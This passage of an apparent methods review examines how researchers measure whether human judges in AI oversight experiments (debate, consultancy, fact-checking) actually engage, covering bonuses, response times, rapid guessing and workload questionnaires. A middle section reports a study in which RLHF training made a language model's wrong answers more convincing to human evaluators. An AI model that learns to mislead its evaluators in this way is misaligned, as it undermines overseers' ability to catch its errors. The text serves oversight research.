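
Vetting has limits even here. The researchers allowed substitutions, and at least one participant handed the task to somebody else.

### Paying for accuracy

A bonus can show whether judges could have tried harder, provided that extra effort makes payment more likely. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues told half the judges about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy or on how far judges moved towards the AI's answer. But the bonus depended on GPT-3.5's accuracy rather than the judge's own. The researchers would later have the model imitate the judge's questioning strategy on 72 new questions, and pay the judge if the model's accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points. Nobody earned the bonus. Judges had no obvious way to improve their chances of payment by checking more claims, so the result is weak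 evidence about whether a better-designed bonus would have raised effort.

Partway through the second study, the researchers changed the terms so that the last 39 judges could earn $15 for each right answer. Among the first 67 judges, those who received AI-written research tips scored 72%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Among the last 39, the scores were 75% and 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus may have encouraged more thorough research, but the researchers changed the instructions at the same time, and the second group was small. Few of these judges spent more than 20 minutes on a question, although they were free to.

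Jain and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their fact-checking study, where a bonus doubled the hourly pay of people rating sentences if they got at least 80% right over six or more ratings. Among raters working without AI help, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. That difference was only just statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons. Raters with a bonus also seemed to work more slowly. If they were trying harder, the extra effort did little for their overall accuracy, as one would expect if the sentences were difficult to check.

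In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn debate study, judges lost money for wrong answers, and more if they were confident, but earned a small amount for abstaining. At first, judges could expect to earn more by abstaining when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers then raised this threshold to 75% and reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. Abstentions on the first judgement rose from 7–8% to 23–26%, so the judges were attending to the rules.

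The researchers made this change after a survey showed that several judges had avoided abstaining, either because they disliked seeming indecisive or because they thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The second reason is clearly a misunderstanding, and neither response times nor pilot scores would have revealed it.

### Assistance that judges may have ignored

Jain and colleagues recruited raters from a Prolific pool they had filtered for general competence. Raters had to answer every question in a short comprehension quiz correctly before starting. To motivate them, the instructions explained why fact-checking AI matters, and also asked them to put quality ahead of quantity. Raters earned an hourly rate, so they had no financial reason to rush. The paper reports no attention check during the ratings.

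In the first round, 475 people rated about 42 sentences each, and the researchers analysed only the first 28 from each person. This cap limits how much one fast worker can influence the result, but it doesn't identify careless raters.

In a later round, two kinds of AI assistance made no detectable difference to raters' performance compared with no assistance, whether the AI was right or wrong. One group saw only the AI's search results, and another saw two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the material. This is plausible for the debate group, because its material was twice as long as the next-longest form of assistance.

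The explanation fits the search results less well. Raters who saw only search results took longer per sentence than any other group, and the researchers suggest that these raters may have been reading carefully. If so, they were trying, but the search results were hard to use. The long times could also include breaks or the raters' own searches, because the team removed only tasks longer than an hour. A record of which results raters opened would help separate these possibilities.

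The same difficulty affects the finding that AI assistance stopped helping as raters gained experience. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, which the researchers attribute mainly to practice. Raters' average pace fell from about 25 ratings an hour to 13 over the same period, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later one includes assisted raters, who work more slowly. Still, the raters may have become more careful as well as more skilled.

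### Answers before and after a debate

In an October 2026 study of debate, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges, each of whom judged one case. This design prevents judges from growing tired or getting into a habit of deferring over many cases, but researchers also cannot compare a judge's behaviour across cases. Judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the debate, chose again, and rated their confidence again.

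After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Recording judges' first answers makes it much less likely that the final score only reflects what they already knew, but guessing could still explain part of the debate group's gain. That group started below 50%, so judges who ignored the debate and guessed again would have risen to 50% on average, which is more than half of the observed gain. The single-adviser group started close to 50%, so guessing again would have barely changed its score.

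A judge who isn't trying may be more likely to repeat the first answer than to guess again, which would produce no gain. Answers that judges gave with high confidence after the debate were more reliable, which wouldn't happen if people were choosing at random, so the confidence ratings also count against widespread guessing.

### Which explanations remain

The table sets out what each record contributes. A "less likely" explanation may still be true of some judges.

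| Study | Main evidence about judges | Less likely | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | Catch trials, response times, strategy survey | Most judges guessed blindly | Many judges skipped or skimmed the arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | Pilot scores, abstentions, survey | Judges ignored the payment rules | Effort lapsed on some cases, or the arguments added nothing to the story |
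| Bowman and colleagues, conversation | Chat transcripts, participants' comments | Participants had no interest in the task | They deferred when unsure, or tried less without the AI |
| Michael and colleagues, debate and consultancy | Extra rounds requested, causes of wrong verdicts | All the errors came from difficult cases | Some judges skimmed and were right by luck |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Final probabilities, written comments | A judge who cited a specific scene was guessing | Judges who wrote little had read little |
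| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Time and comprehension rules, transcripts, answers before and after | Judges rushed through, or always copied the AI | Many deferred after a few minutes, or tried and failed |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Vetting, screen recordings, repeated probabilities | Judges had no chance to check the AI's claims | Motivation varied, or the tips were poor |
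| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | Comprehension quiz, time per rating, bonus | Raters misunderstood the basic task | Raters ignored some assistance, or used it without benefit |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy | Answers and confidence before and after | Prior knowledge or fatigue explains the gain | Fresh guesses account for part of the gain, or debate held attention better |

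## Using time on task

Time on task is the recorded time between a judge seeing a case and deciding it. It is the easiest measure of effort to collect, because experiment software can record it without asking the judge to do anything extra. It is also easy to misread, because it includes any time the judge spends on something other than the case.

### What a long or a short time can mean

Suppose one judge spends six minutes on the Teena debate and another decides in 40 seconds. The first may have carefully worked out which scene each quotation comes from, as researchers hope. But that judge may instead have found the two answers almost impossible to tell apart, misunderstood the task and reread the transcript looking for the more eloquent debater, or taken a break. The second judge may have skipped the transcript and gone straight to the slider. Or that judge may read quickly and have turned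 directly to the point on which the answers differ, or the debaters may have explained that point so clearly that there was little left to work out.

The time a judge takes therefore depends on both the judge and the case. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* found that in digital reading tasks, students took longer on harder tasks, better readers took longer than weaker ones, and students who enjoyed reading took slightly longer. *Faster ≠ Smarter* found that children spent the most time on tasks whose difficulty matched their ability. If judges behave similarly, some may decide quickly because the case is too hard for them rather than because they are careless.

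Quick decisions in an oversight experiment may only mean that the cases were one-sided. In other fields, some researchers wrongly concluded that people are instinctively selfish, and others that people are instinctively generous, based on which choice people made faster. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that people also choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. After allowing for this, Krajbich's team found that neither kind of choice was systematically faster. The team could also reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness by changing the options on offer.

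### Why slower judges may be more or less accurate

Evidence from testing suggests that we can't check the measure by seeing whether slower decisions are more often right. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) studied 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in Germany, who worked through computer-based tasks with no time limit. Some tasks involved reading a text, and others involved solving a practical problem with search engines and web pages, which takes planning.

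People who took longer were less likely to be right on the reading tasks and more likely to be right on the problem-solving tasks. The coefficients were −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving, measured as the change in the log-odds of a right answer for each unit of log time. If these are natural logs, taking twice as long on an average task was associated with odds of success about a third lower in reading and almost 50% higher in problem solving.

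Within each type of task, the relation also varied with difficulty and, in problem solving, with skill. In reading, fast answers had the largest advantage on easy tasks. Slow answers helped most on hard tasks in problem solving, and helped skilled people less. Goldhammer and colleagues explain this by how much of a task a person can do automatically. A fluent reader is both quick and accurate, so a long time on an easy text suggests that the reader is struggling. A new problem requires deliberate steps, and people who hurry leave some out. These findings compare different people, but someone who rushes a given task will usually still be less accurate than if they had taken longer.

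Later work supports the general pattern but shows that it depends heavily on the test. *Automatic for the kids* describes further studies in which people who spent longer on complex problems did better, especially on the harder ones. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, analysed practice tests taken by 2,640 applicants to German medical schools. On puzzles made of geometric figures, faster answers were more often right overall, but slower answers were more often right when weaker participants attempted difficult puzzles. On verbal reasoning, slower answers were more often right. The relation between a person's speed and accuracy on one test only weakly predicted the same relation on another, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.22.

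Judging a debate combines work that is routine for most adults, such as reading the transcript, with work that isn't, such as noticing that a genuine quotation comes from the wrong scene. Time and accuracy could therefore be correlated positively, negatively or not at all, even if every judge is trying. Parrish and colleagues found that slower judges were no more accurate, but effort may still have helped, because careful work on hard cases could have been offset by slow struggling on easy ones.

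### Rapid guesses

Very short times are easier to interpret, since nobody can answer a question properly before reading it. Educational researchers call an answer given that quickly a rapid guess. Wise (2017), in *Rapid-guessing behavior*, concludes that such answers indicate disengagement in both high-stakes and low-stakes tests. Students taking a high-stakes test often guess rapidly because they are running out of time, whereas students with nothing to gain do so at scattered points throughout the test.

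Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, turned this into a score for each person. The researcher sets a time threshold for every question and then calculates

response-time effort = answers slower than the threshold / all answers

A judge who decides 40 cases, six of them faster than the threshold, scores 34/40, or 0.85. This score resembles the judge's engagement rate *e*, but it counts every slow answer as engaged.

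The simplest threshold is a single time for all cases, but this makes little sense if some transcripts are three times as long as others. Researchers can instead plot the times for each case and look for a dip between two humps, one of rapid guesses and one of considered answers. They can also sort the answers by time and find the point where accuracy rises above chance. Both methods need many answers to each case. The second also fails when judges can see an AI system's answer. A judge who takes three seconds to copy a system that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, so the fast answers won't show the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

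Wise and Gao (2017) note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that response-time effort is also meant only for questions with listed answers that a person must answer before moving on. A judge who questions an AI adviser also spends time typing and waiting for replies, so even one who makes little effort can easily exceed a threshold designed for multiple-choice tests.

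Rapid answering can be common when nothing depends on the result, as it was in the practice tests that Krämer and colleagues analysed. Of the 4,527 people who completed all four tests, 1,756 averaged less than six seconds a question on at least one test, and 1,603 of those also got every question wrong on at least one test. The researchers suspect that many only wanted to see what the questions looked like. Oversight judges usually have more reason to try because they are paid, but an experimenter who checks only total session time could miss a group like this.

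Surveys pose a different problem, because most survey questions have no right answer. In *Racing the Clock* (2022), Read, Wolters and Berinsky group respondents by their pattern of response times across many questions. They argue that dividing people into the fast and the attentive overlooks a third group, the slow and inattentive, whom no minimum time will catch. Some of these people answer while doing something else.

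### When judges use all the time they have

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used time on task to argue that its judges' effort had not dropped. The experiment tested whether training an AI system on human approval makes its mistakes harder to notice. In this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second AI model, the reward model, usually stands in for people and rewards the answers they would approve of. Judges evaluated answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

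For reading questions, 35 freelancers saw a passage and the system's argument for one of two answers, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Training barely improved the system's accuracy but made its mistakes more convincing. On cases that the system got wrong both before and after training, the share of its outputs that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% for reading questions with one reward model, from 47% to 70% for reading questions with another, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

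Judges might have tried less hard on the trained system's outputs. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues compared how long judges spent on each system's outputs. On reading questions, judges used the full three minutes with both systems. On programs, they averaged 558 seconds with the trained system and 540 seconds with the untrained one. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained system's programs. The researchers concluded that judges had put similar or greater effort into evaluating the trained system.

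The reading result can't support that conclusion, because the measure had reached its ceiling. With a limit of 180 seconds, a judge who needs 190 seconds and one who needs ten minutes produce the same record. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read, so judges had to choose what to read. They could have spent most of their three minutes checking the passage with one version and reading the argument with the other, and the totals would still have matched.

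Judges spent the full three minutes even though finishing early would have raised their hourly pay, so wholesale skipping is unlikely. They earned $3 for a right answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, however long they took.

The programming averages were also close to the limit, but they are more informative. If nobody could exceed 600 seconds, an average of 558 means that at most 14% of decisions took less than five minutes, and an average of 540 means that at most 20% did, so judges rarely gave up early with either version. The 18-second difference is harder to interpret, because some code takes longer to judge even if the judge tries no harder. Wen and colleagues found that the trained system's wrong programs were less readable, with more complex branching and fewer helper functions (separate pieces of code for single jobs).

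The number of tests a judge writes has a similar weakness. One failed test proves a program wrong, so a judge can stop there. The untrained system's wrong programs typically failed the first test, while some of the trained system's wrong programs passed every test the judge tried, usually three to five. A judge who is willing to write four tests for any program might therefore write one for a program that fails immediately and four for a wrong program that passes them all.

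The study's other precautions are better evidence that the judges were generally committed. After a training phase, the researchers kept 35 of 45 freelancers, dropping people with very low accuracy and especially those who blindly agreed with the system. They kept 10 of 20 programmers, removing those who cheated or were careless. Error rates also rose for most individual judges (71% and 76% of them in the two reading comparisons and 90% in programming), so a few careless people can't explain the result. Still, none of this shows that judges were equally engaged with the two versions.

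A 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raises a separate objection to how Wen and colleagues trained the system. During training on the reading questions, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model received none of the story. The system therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could earn rewards only by sounding right. When the critics gave both models the full story, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised the system's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell.

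The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human judges. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues responded that the limited information was intentional, although their paper doesn't mention it. The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training would produce such a misleading system, and it doesn't change the judges' recorded times. However, the training setup also capped programs at 384 tokens, which the critics suggest may have encouraged the system to write denser code. If so, the cap could account for part of the extra 18 seconds.

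### When judges get faster

Judges can take less time because they have better help. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the person being sued had not responded. Before a court in Los Angeles can rule for the debt collector, court staff must check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this check, and each reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements. Half worked alone, while the other half saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the pages they came from.

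Students with the AI system spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Time fell most where unaided students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, students with AI help were 34% faster at finding the date of the last payment and made 47% fewer errors. Students could check in one place whether the files contained proof that the person had agreed to the debt, and the time spent on that requirement fell by only 7%, which could have been chance. This pattern would fit a system that mainly cut out searching.

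Students would also have gained about four points by copying the AI system every time, so the cases where the system was wrong are better evidence of engagement. Students rejected most of its wrong recommendations, though they also accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Many of the aided students must have been checking the recommendations, and they took less time than the unaided students needed to find the evidence themselves.

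Assistance can also save time without clearly improving decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company checked answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web. Each person used both a standard record of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds, and the researchers found no meaningful change in accuracy. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard record. People may therefore have saved some of the time by trusting the agent more than they should have, although 12 people are too few to be sure.

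| Study | Comparison | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Before and after the AI system's training | 540 to 558 seconds per program | 69% to 54% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Without and with AI recommendations | About 49 to 37 seconds per requirement | 88% to 94% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Standard and new display | 233 to 221 seconds per answer | 73% to 77%, no clear difference |

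### Time limits and forced delays

Researchers often limit time to control costs or to imitate a busy workplace. Krämer and colleagues cite research in which people's scores with and without time limits were only moderately correlated, so a limit partly changes which ability a test measures. A limit also removes information about effort. In the court study, the students had ten minutes per case, and the average times imply that they typically needed about six minutes without help and a little over four with it. The limit was therefore long enough for a difference to appear. Worledge and colleagues point out that if both groups had used the full ten minutes, the experiment would have shown no time saving.

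Accuracy can also depend on what the software does when time runs out. In the court study, it marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Each requirement was satisfied in at least 84% of the reviewed cases, so these automatic answers would usually have been correct. Experimenters should record them separately from the answers that judges chose.

A softer limit preserves more of the data. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed participants a timer that turned red after five minutes and gently reminded anyone who did not notice, but let them continue. If a strict limit is necessary, researchers can first run a pilot without one to see how long judges take, then set the limit where few will reach it. They should report what share of decisions reached the limit with each protocol. In the analysis, a decision at a 180-second limit should count as "at least 180 seconds". Statisticians call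 such values censored, and standard survival analysis methods can handle them.

Forced delays cause the opposite problem. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed 251 judges pairs of short essays and asked which one a human had written. (Both writers could use a chatbot, but Tabach had warned one of them that software would scan the essay for AI text.) To discourage automatic answers, Tabach made judges wait ten seconds before choosing. A quarter of all decisions still came within 10.6 seconds. If the clock started when the essays appeared, these judges clicked almost as soon as they could.

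The fastest judges showed almost no preference, choosing the unwarned writer's essay 51.6% of the time. The three slower groups each chose it between 43% and 45% of the time, leaning slightly towards the warned writer. Each pair showed about 300 words of preview text, which takes about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so making judges wait ten seconds before choosing guarantees very little reading. It also hides the difference between a judge who would have clicked after two seconds and one who would have clicked after nine. An experimenter who uses a delay should measure time from both its start and its end, and look for a cluster of decisions just after the button becomes available.

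### Recording usable times

The software should record the time a judge spends on each page, because a total for the whole case doesn't show how the judge spent it. A debate might have one page for the question, one for each round and one for the decision. The page times could then show, for example, that a judge spent two minutes on the opening arguments and four seconds on the rebuttals. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, separate times for the passage and the argument could have shown whether judges divided their three minutes differently after training.

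Recorded times can also include breaks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people who were marking passages they liked or disliked in AI answers. To reduce the influence of breaks, they dropped any time more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data). This rule is easy to apply, but it can remove slow, careful work and may miss fast answers. If the median and the interquartile range are both 60 seconds, the rule keeps everything from −30 to 150 seconds, including a one-second answer.

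It is better for the software to record idle periods directly, by noting when the judge switches to another window and when the mouse and keyboard have been still for a long time. Reading produces little movement, so the cut-off for stillness has to be longer than a slow reader needs for one screen. A screen of 200 words takes 50 seconds at 240 words a minute and 100 seconds at half that speed, so two minutes is a reasonable cut-off. A judge who switches windows may be looking something up, so researchers should keep both the total time and the time without idle periods, and check whether their conclusions depend on which they use.

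They can then set a minimum reading time for each case. Adults typically read English silently at about 240 words a minute, so a 600-word transcript takes about 150 seconds. A judge who decides after 20 seconds would have had to read 1,800 words a minute, so that judge did not read the whole transcript before deciding. A time just below 150 seconds is not suspicious, because the judge may have found the decisive sentence early and stopped. It is safer to label decisions as too fast using a higher reading speed, such as 500 words a minute, which gives a minimum of 72 seconds here. The calculation should include only text that the judge has to read, since a careful judge needs less time when the protocol correctly highlights the one passage that matters.

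Word counts also make comparisons between protocols fairer. Suppose judges spend two minutes on a 900-word debate and two minutes on a 450-word consultancy. At 240 words a minute, the consultancy judges could have read everything, but the debate judges could have read only about half.

### Modelling how long a decision should take

A reading floor catches impossible speeds, but it ignores differences between judges and between cases of the same length. A statistical model can allow for both. Goldhammer and colleagues describe a basic equation by the psychometrician Wim van der Linden, in which the expected log time is the time demand of the task minus the person's speed. With noise added, the log time of judge *j* on case *i* is

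ln *tᵢⱼ* = λ*ᵢ* − τ*ⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

where λ*ᵢ* reflects how much time the case demands, τ*ⱼ* is the judge's speed and ε*ᵢⱼ* is random variation. Logs are useful because a few very long times would otherwise dominate the estimates, and because they compare times as ratios, so that taking half as long as expected counts as much as taking twice as long.

Suppose a typical judge needs 60 seconds for a case, and a particular judge usually takes 80% of the typical time, so the expected time is 48 seconds. If this judge decides in 12 seconds, the difference in logs is ln(12/48) = −1.39. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the decision was 1.39/0.5, or about 2.8, standard deviations faster than expected. If the variation follows a bell curve, only about three decisions in a thousand would be that fast by chance. We should expect a few such decisions in a large experiment,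 but a judge who has several of them probably stopped reading on some cases.

The model misses judges who skim everything. If someone spends a quarter of the typical time on every case, the model fits them as a very fast worker, and no single decision looks unusual. Likewise, if everyone skims the long debates, the model predicts short times for long debates. The reading floor catches both problems because it doesn't depend on what other judges did.

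Large numbers of rapid answers also distort the model's estimate of normal variation. Suppose 70% of decisions on similar cases centre on 48 seconds and 30% centre on 12 seconds, each group with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5. Treating them as one group raises the standard deviation to about 0.8 and lowers the average, so a 12-second decision is only 1.2 standard deviations below it. Krämer and colleagues could not use the rule from earlier studies, which removed log times more than three standard deviations from the mean, because so many of their participants had answered extremely fast. They instead discarded single answers given within five seconds and those that took 250 seconds or more. An oversight experimenter can estimate normal variation from a closely supervised pilot, or remove decisions below the reading floor before fitting the model.

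The model also needs several decisions from each judge to estimate that judge's speed. It can't be used for Carro and colleagues' study, which had one case per judge, and it gives only a rough estimate for Recchia and colleagues' first study, which had four. With so few cases, the reading floor and the times for each page are more useful.

### Why short times reveal more than long ones

Engaged judges need time to take in the material before they decide, so a very short time is much more likely to come from a judge who was not engaged. A long time is less informative, because any judge, engaged or not, can leave a page open.

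A very short decision time can be stronger evidence that a judge was disengaged than a long time is that the judge was engaged. In a hypothetical experiment, judges engage on half of all decisions. They take less than 20 seconds on 1 in 100 engaged decisions, perhaps because they spotted a decisive sentence, and on 60 in 100 disengaged ones. Only one in 61 of the decisions under 20 seconds would then be engaged. If judges also take more than three minutes on 40 in 100 engaged decisions, and on 20 in 100 disengaged ones because they were confused about the task or had turned to something else, two-thirds of those long decisions would be engaged.

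Timing data can therefore set an upper limit on *e*, the engagement rate. If 12% of decisions came too fast for anyone to have read the material they depended on, judges engaged on at most 88%. This limit may differ between protocols, so researchers should report it for each. Dropping the fast judges could bias the comparison between protocols, because the protocol may have caused them to hurry. Researchers need evidence other than time to tell whether judges engaged on the decisions above the floor.

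## Asking judges about workload and effort

Judges often know things that a recorded time can't show, such as whether they spent four minutes weighing the arguments or answering the phone. Researchers can ask them, and usually do so with a workload questionnaire. But workload is the demand a task places on a person, while effort is the work the person chooses to put in, so a judge can put very little effort into a demanding case.

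### The six items of the NASA-TLX

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which came out of NASA's research on pilots. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* reviewed ratings of ten possible sources of workload from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to flight simulation. People mark each of the questionnaire's six items on a line with 20 equal steps, and researchers convert each mark to a number from 0 to 100. The definitions below follow NASA's manual.

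| Item | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | Low to high |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the task | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
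| Effort | How hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to reach that level of performance | Low to high |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated and stressed the person felt, as opposed to content and relaxed | Low to high |

The three demand items concern what the task imposes on the person, and the other three concern how the person interacts with the task. The effort item comes closest to what an oversight experimenter wants to measure, but judges answering it rate how hard they *had* to work for the result they got. A judge who gave up on a hard case and one who worked carefully through an easy case can both truthfully answer "not very".

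The performance scale also causes mistakes because a high number means a poor result. NASA warns in its instructions that this order has confused some people.

### From six ratings to one score

In the full procedure, people also compare the items with one another. They see all 15 possible pairs, such as effort and frustration, and choose the item in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. An item's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is

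workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

where *r* is the rating of each item and *w* is its weight. People do the comparisons once for each type of task, so a judge who reads 40 debates would do them only once. NASA added the weights because people mean different things by workload, and because different tasks are hard for different reasons.

Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" score. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. The raw score was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted one, sometimes less, and sometimes equally sensitive.

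The two versions can still give quite different numbers. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had seven people complete the full procedure after a chart-reading task. Their average score was 52 without the weights and 65 with them. Researchers therefore need to report which version they used, but few do. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, examined 75 papers from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Fourteen explicitly reported using the raw version, and two reported using the weighted version.

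### Single questions about effort

Two other scales each measure effort with a single question. The educational psychologist Fred Paas published one in 1992, in a study of statistics teaching. After each problem, students rated the mental effort they had invested from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). Paas adapted it from a scale of how difficult people found a task, and education researchers often use the answers to estimate how much load their teaching materials impose. That only works if students are trying, and an oversight experimenter can't assume that judges are.

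Fred Zijlstra developed the Rating Scale Mental Effort in the Netherlands to study people at work. It is a line numbered from 0 to 150, with nine labels from "absolutely no effort" to "extreme effort". The top label is at about 112, so respondents can give a rating above "extreme effort".

Either scale takes a few seconds to complete, so researchers can use it after every case. Both measure judges' reported effort more directly than an overall workload score does. But a low rating could come from an easy case or from a judge who gave up, so researchers also need to ask how difficult the case was.

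### Two judges with the same score

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, judge the Teena debate and then fill in the NASA-TLX. Ana works out which scene each quotation comes from and finds it hard. Ben is bored by the transcript, reads only the opening arguments and clicks an answer.

| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 85 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 60 |
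| Performance (100 is poor) | 35 | 80 |
| Effort | 90 | 15 |
| Frustration | 45 | 90 |
| Raw score | 50 | 50 |

Ben's frustration and low opinion of his own performance offset his low effort, so his raw score is the same as Ana's. Weighting may not separate them either. If Ana gives effort a weight of 5, mental demand 4, temporal demand 3, performance 2 and frustration 1, her weighted score is 1,025/15. If Ben gives frustration 5, temporal demand 4, mental demand 3, performance 2 and effort 1, his is 1,015/15. Both scores round to 68.

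If a protocol made every judge like Ana become like Ben, average workload would not change. Researchers who use the NASA-TLX to study engagement should therefore report the six items separately and look at effort alongside mental demand.

### Why workload and performance can part ways

Reported workload does not reliably indicate how well someone did. Yeh (1986), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, uses "dissociation" for cases where people perform better on one version of a task but find it harder. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, suggest this happens because performance depends on how many mental resources people invest, how efficiently they use them, and whether parts of the task compete for the same ones, while perceived workload increases with the amount people invest and the demands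 on working memory.

On this theory, a bonus that makes judges try harder could raise both their accuracy and their reported workload. A protocol that saves them from having to remember three rounds of argument might raise accuracy while lowering workload. High workload therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a protocol is flawed, and low workload may mean either that the protocol helped or that judges stopped trying. Hart adds that people can report very high workload on undemanding monitoring tasks because they are bored.

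*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compares NASA-TLX ratings with performance on a range of tasks. It draws on work by Hancock and Matthews, who describe "insensitivity", where either workload or performance changes and the other doesn't. People who reported more effort tended to do better on three vigilance tasks, which required them to keep watching for a signal, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32. On tasks that involved memory, arithmetic, learning, surveillance or driving, no correlation between effort and performance was larger than 0.11.

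This is weak support for effort ratings, since even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in performance. But a near-zero correlation doesn't prove the ratings are wrong. Ability probably matters more in arithmetic than in watching a screen, and people who find arithmetic hard may try harder and still do worse.

A driving study that Matthews and colleagues describe raises a more troubling problem for measuring chosen effort. Drivers in a simulator rated their effort lower when the lanes were wider, even though they drove considerably faster. The researchers suggest that people tend to rate what happens to them. If judges do the same, they may report high effort on a long transcript just because it was long.

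Physical measurements can't easily show whether a workload rating is accurate. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had 150 people do four simulated military monitoring tasks, and recorded their brain activity, heart activity, eye movements and workload ratings. The individual measures were reliable, and several responded to task demands, but the researchers found no general workload factor behind them. So if a judge reports high effort but their heart activity doesn't change, that isn't good evidence that the judge exaggerated.

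### A failed test of sensitivity

Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the NASA-TLX did not detect a clear change in difficulty. They analysed data from 98 people who typed sentences with a single key, pressing it when the group of letters they wanted lit up. For some participants, the highlight moved twice as fast. These people needed 11.8 scans per character, compared with 5.6 for the others, yet their raw workload score averaged 48, against 52 for the others, a difference that could easily have been chance.

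The design may explain part of this failure, because each person typed at only one speed and had no slower or faster version to compare it with. Hart warns that people fit their ratings to the range of experiences they have in an experiment. When the same people repeated the task at the same speed, the average stayed at about 50, so the ratings were at least stable.

The experiment also raises a problem with interpreting the items separately. Participants filled in a second workload questionnaire too, which brought the total to 23 items. Effort and mental demand were the two most redundant, and by the researchers' figures the other items predicted about 94–95% of the variation in each. Participants seem to have barely distinguished how hard they worked from how much the task demanded. The typing task may have tied effort to demand, because participants had to finish the sentence. A judge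 in an oversight experiment can stop trying and still click an answer, so the two can differ more there. Researchers should check that they do differ before drawing conclusions from the difference.

### The dispute over the combined score

Averaging the six items is only meaningful if equal steps on the scale represent equal changes, so that a step from 20 to 30 represents the same change as a step from 70 to 80. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) tested this in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* and found that researchers can usually treat the items that way when they analyse groups. An individual's ratings only give an order, so a judge who rates one case 80 and another 40 found the first more effortful, but not necessarily twice as effortful. They concluded that neither way of combining the items into a workload score is meaningful, and recommended analysing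 the items without combining them.

The questionnaire also scores only 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale development, according to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). In their sample of papers, Babaei and colleagues found 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measures, including "difficulty", "cognitive load" and "effort". Fourteen of the papers had changed its scales, for instance by using seven points.

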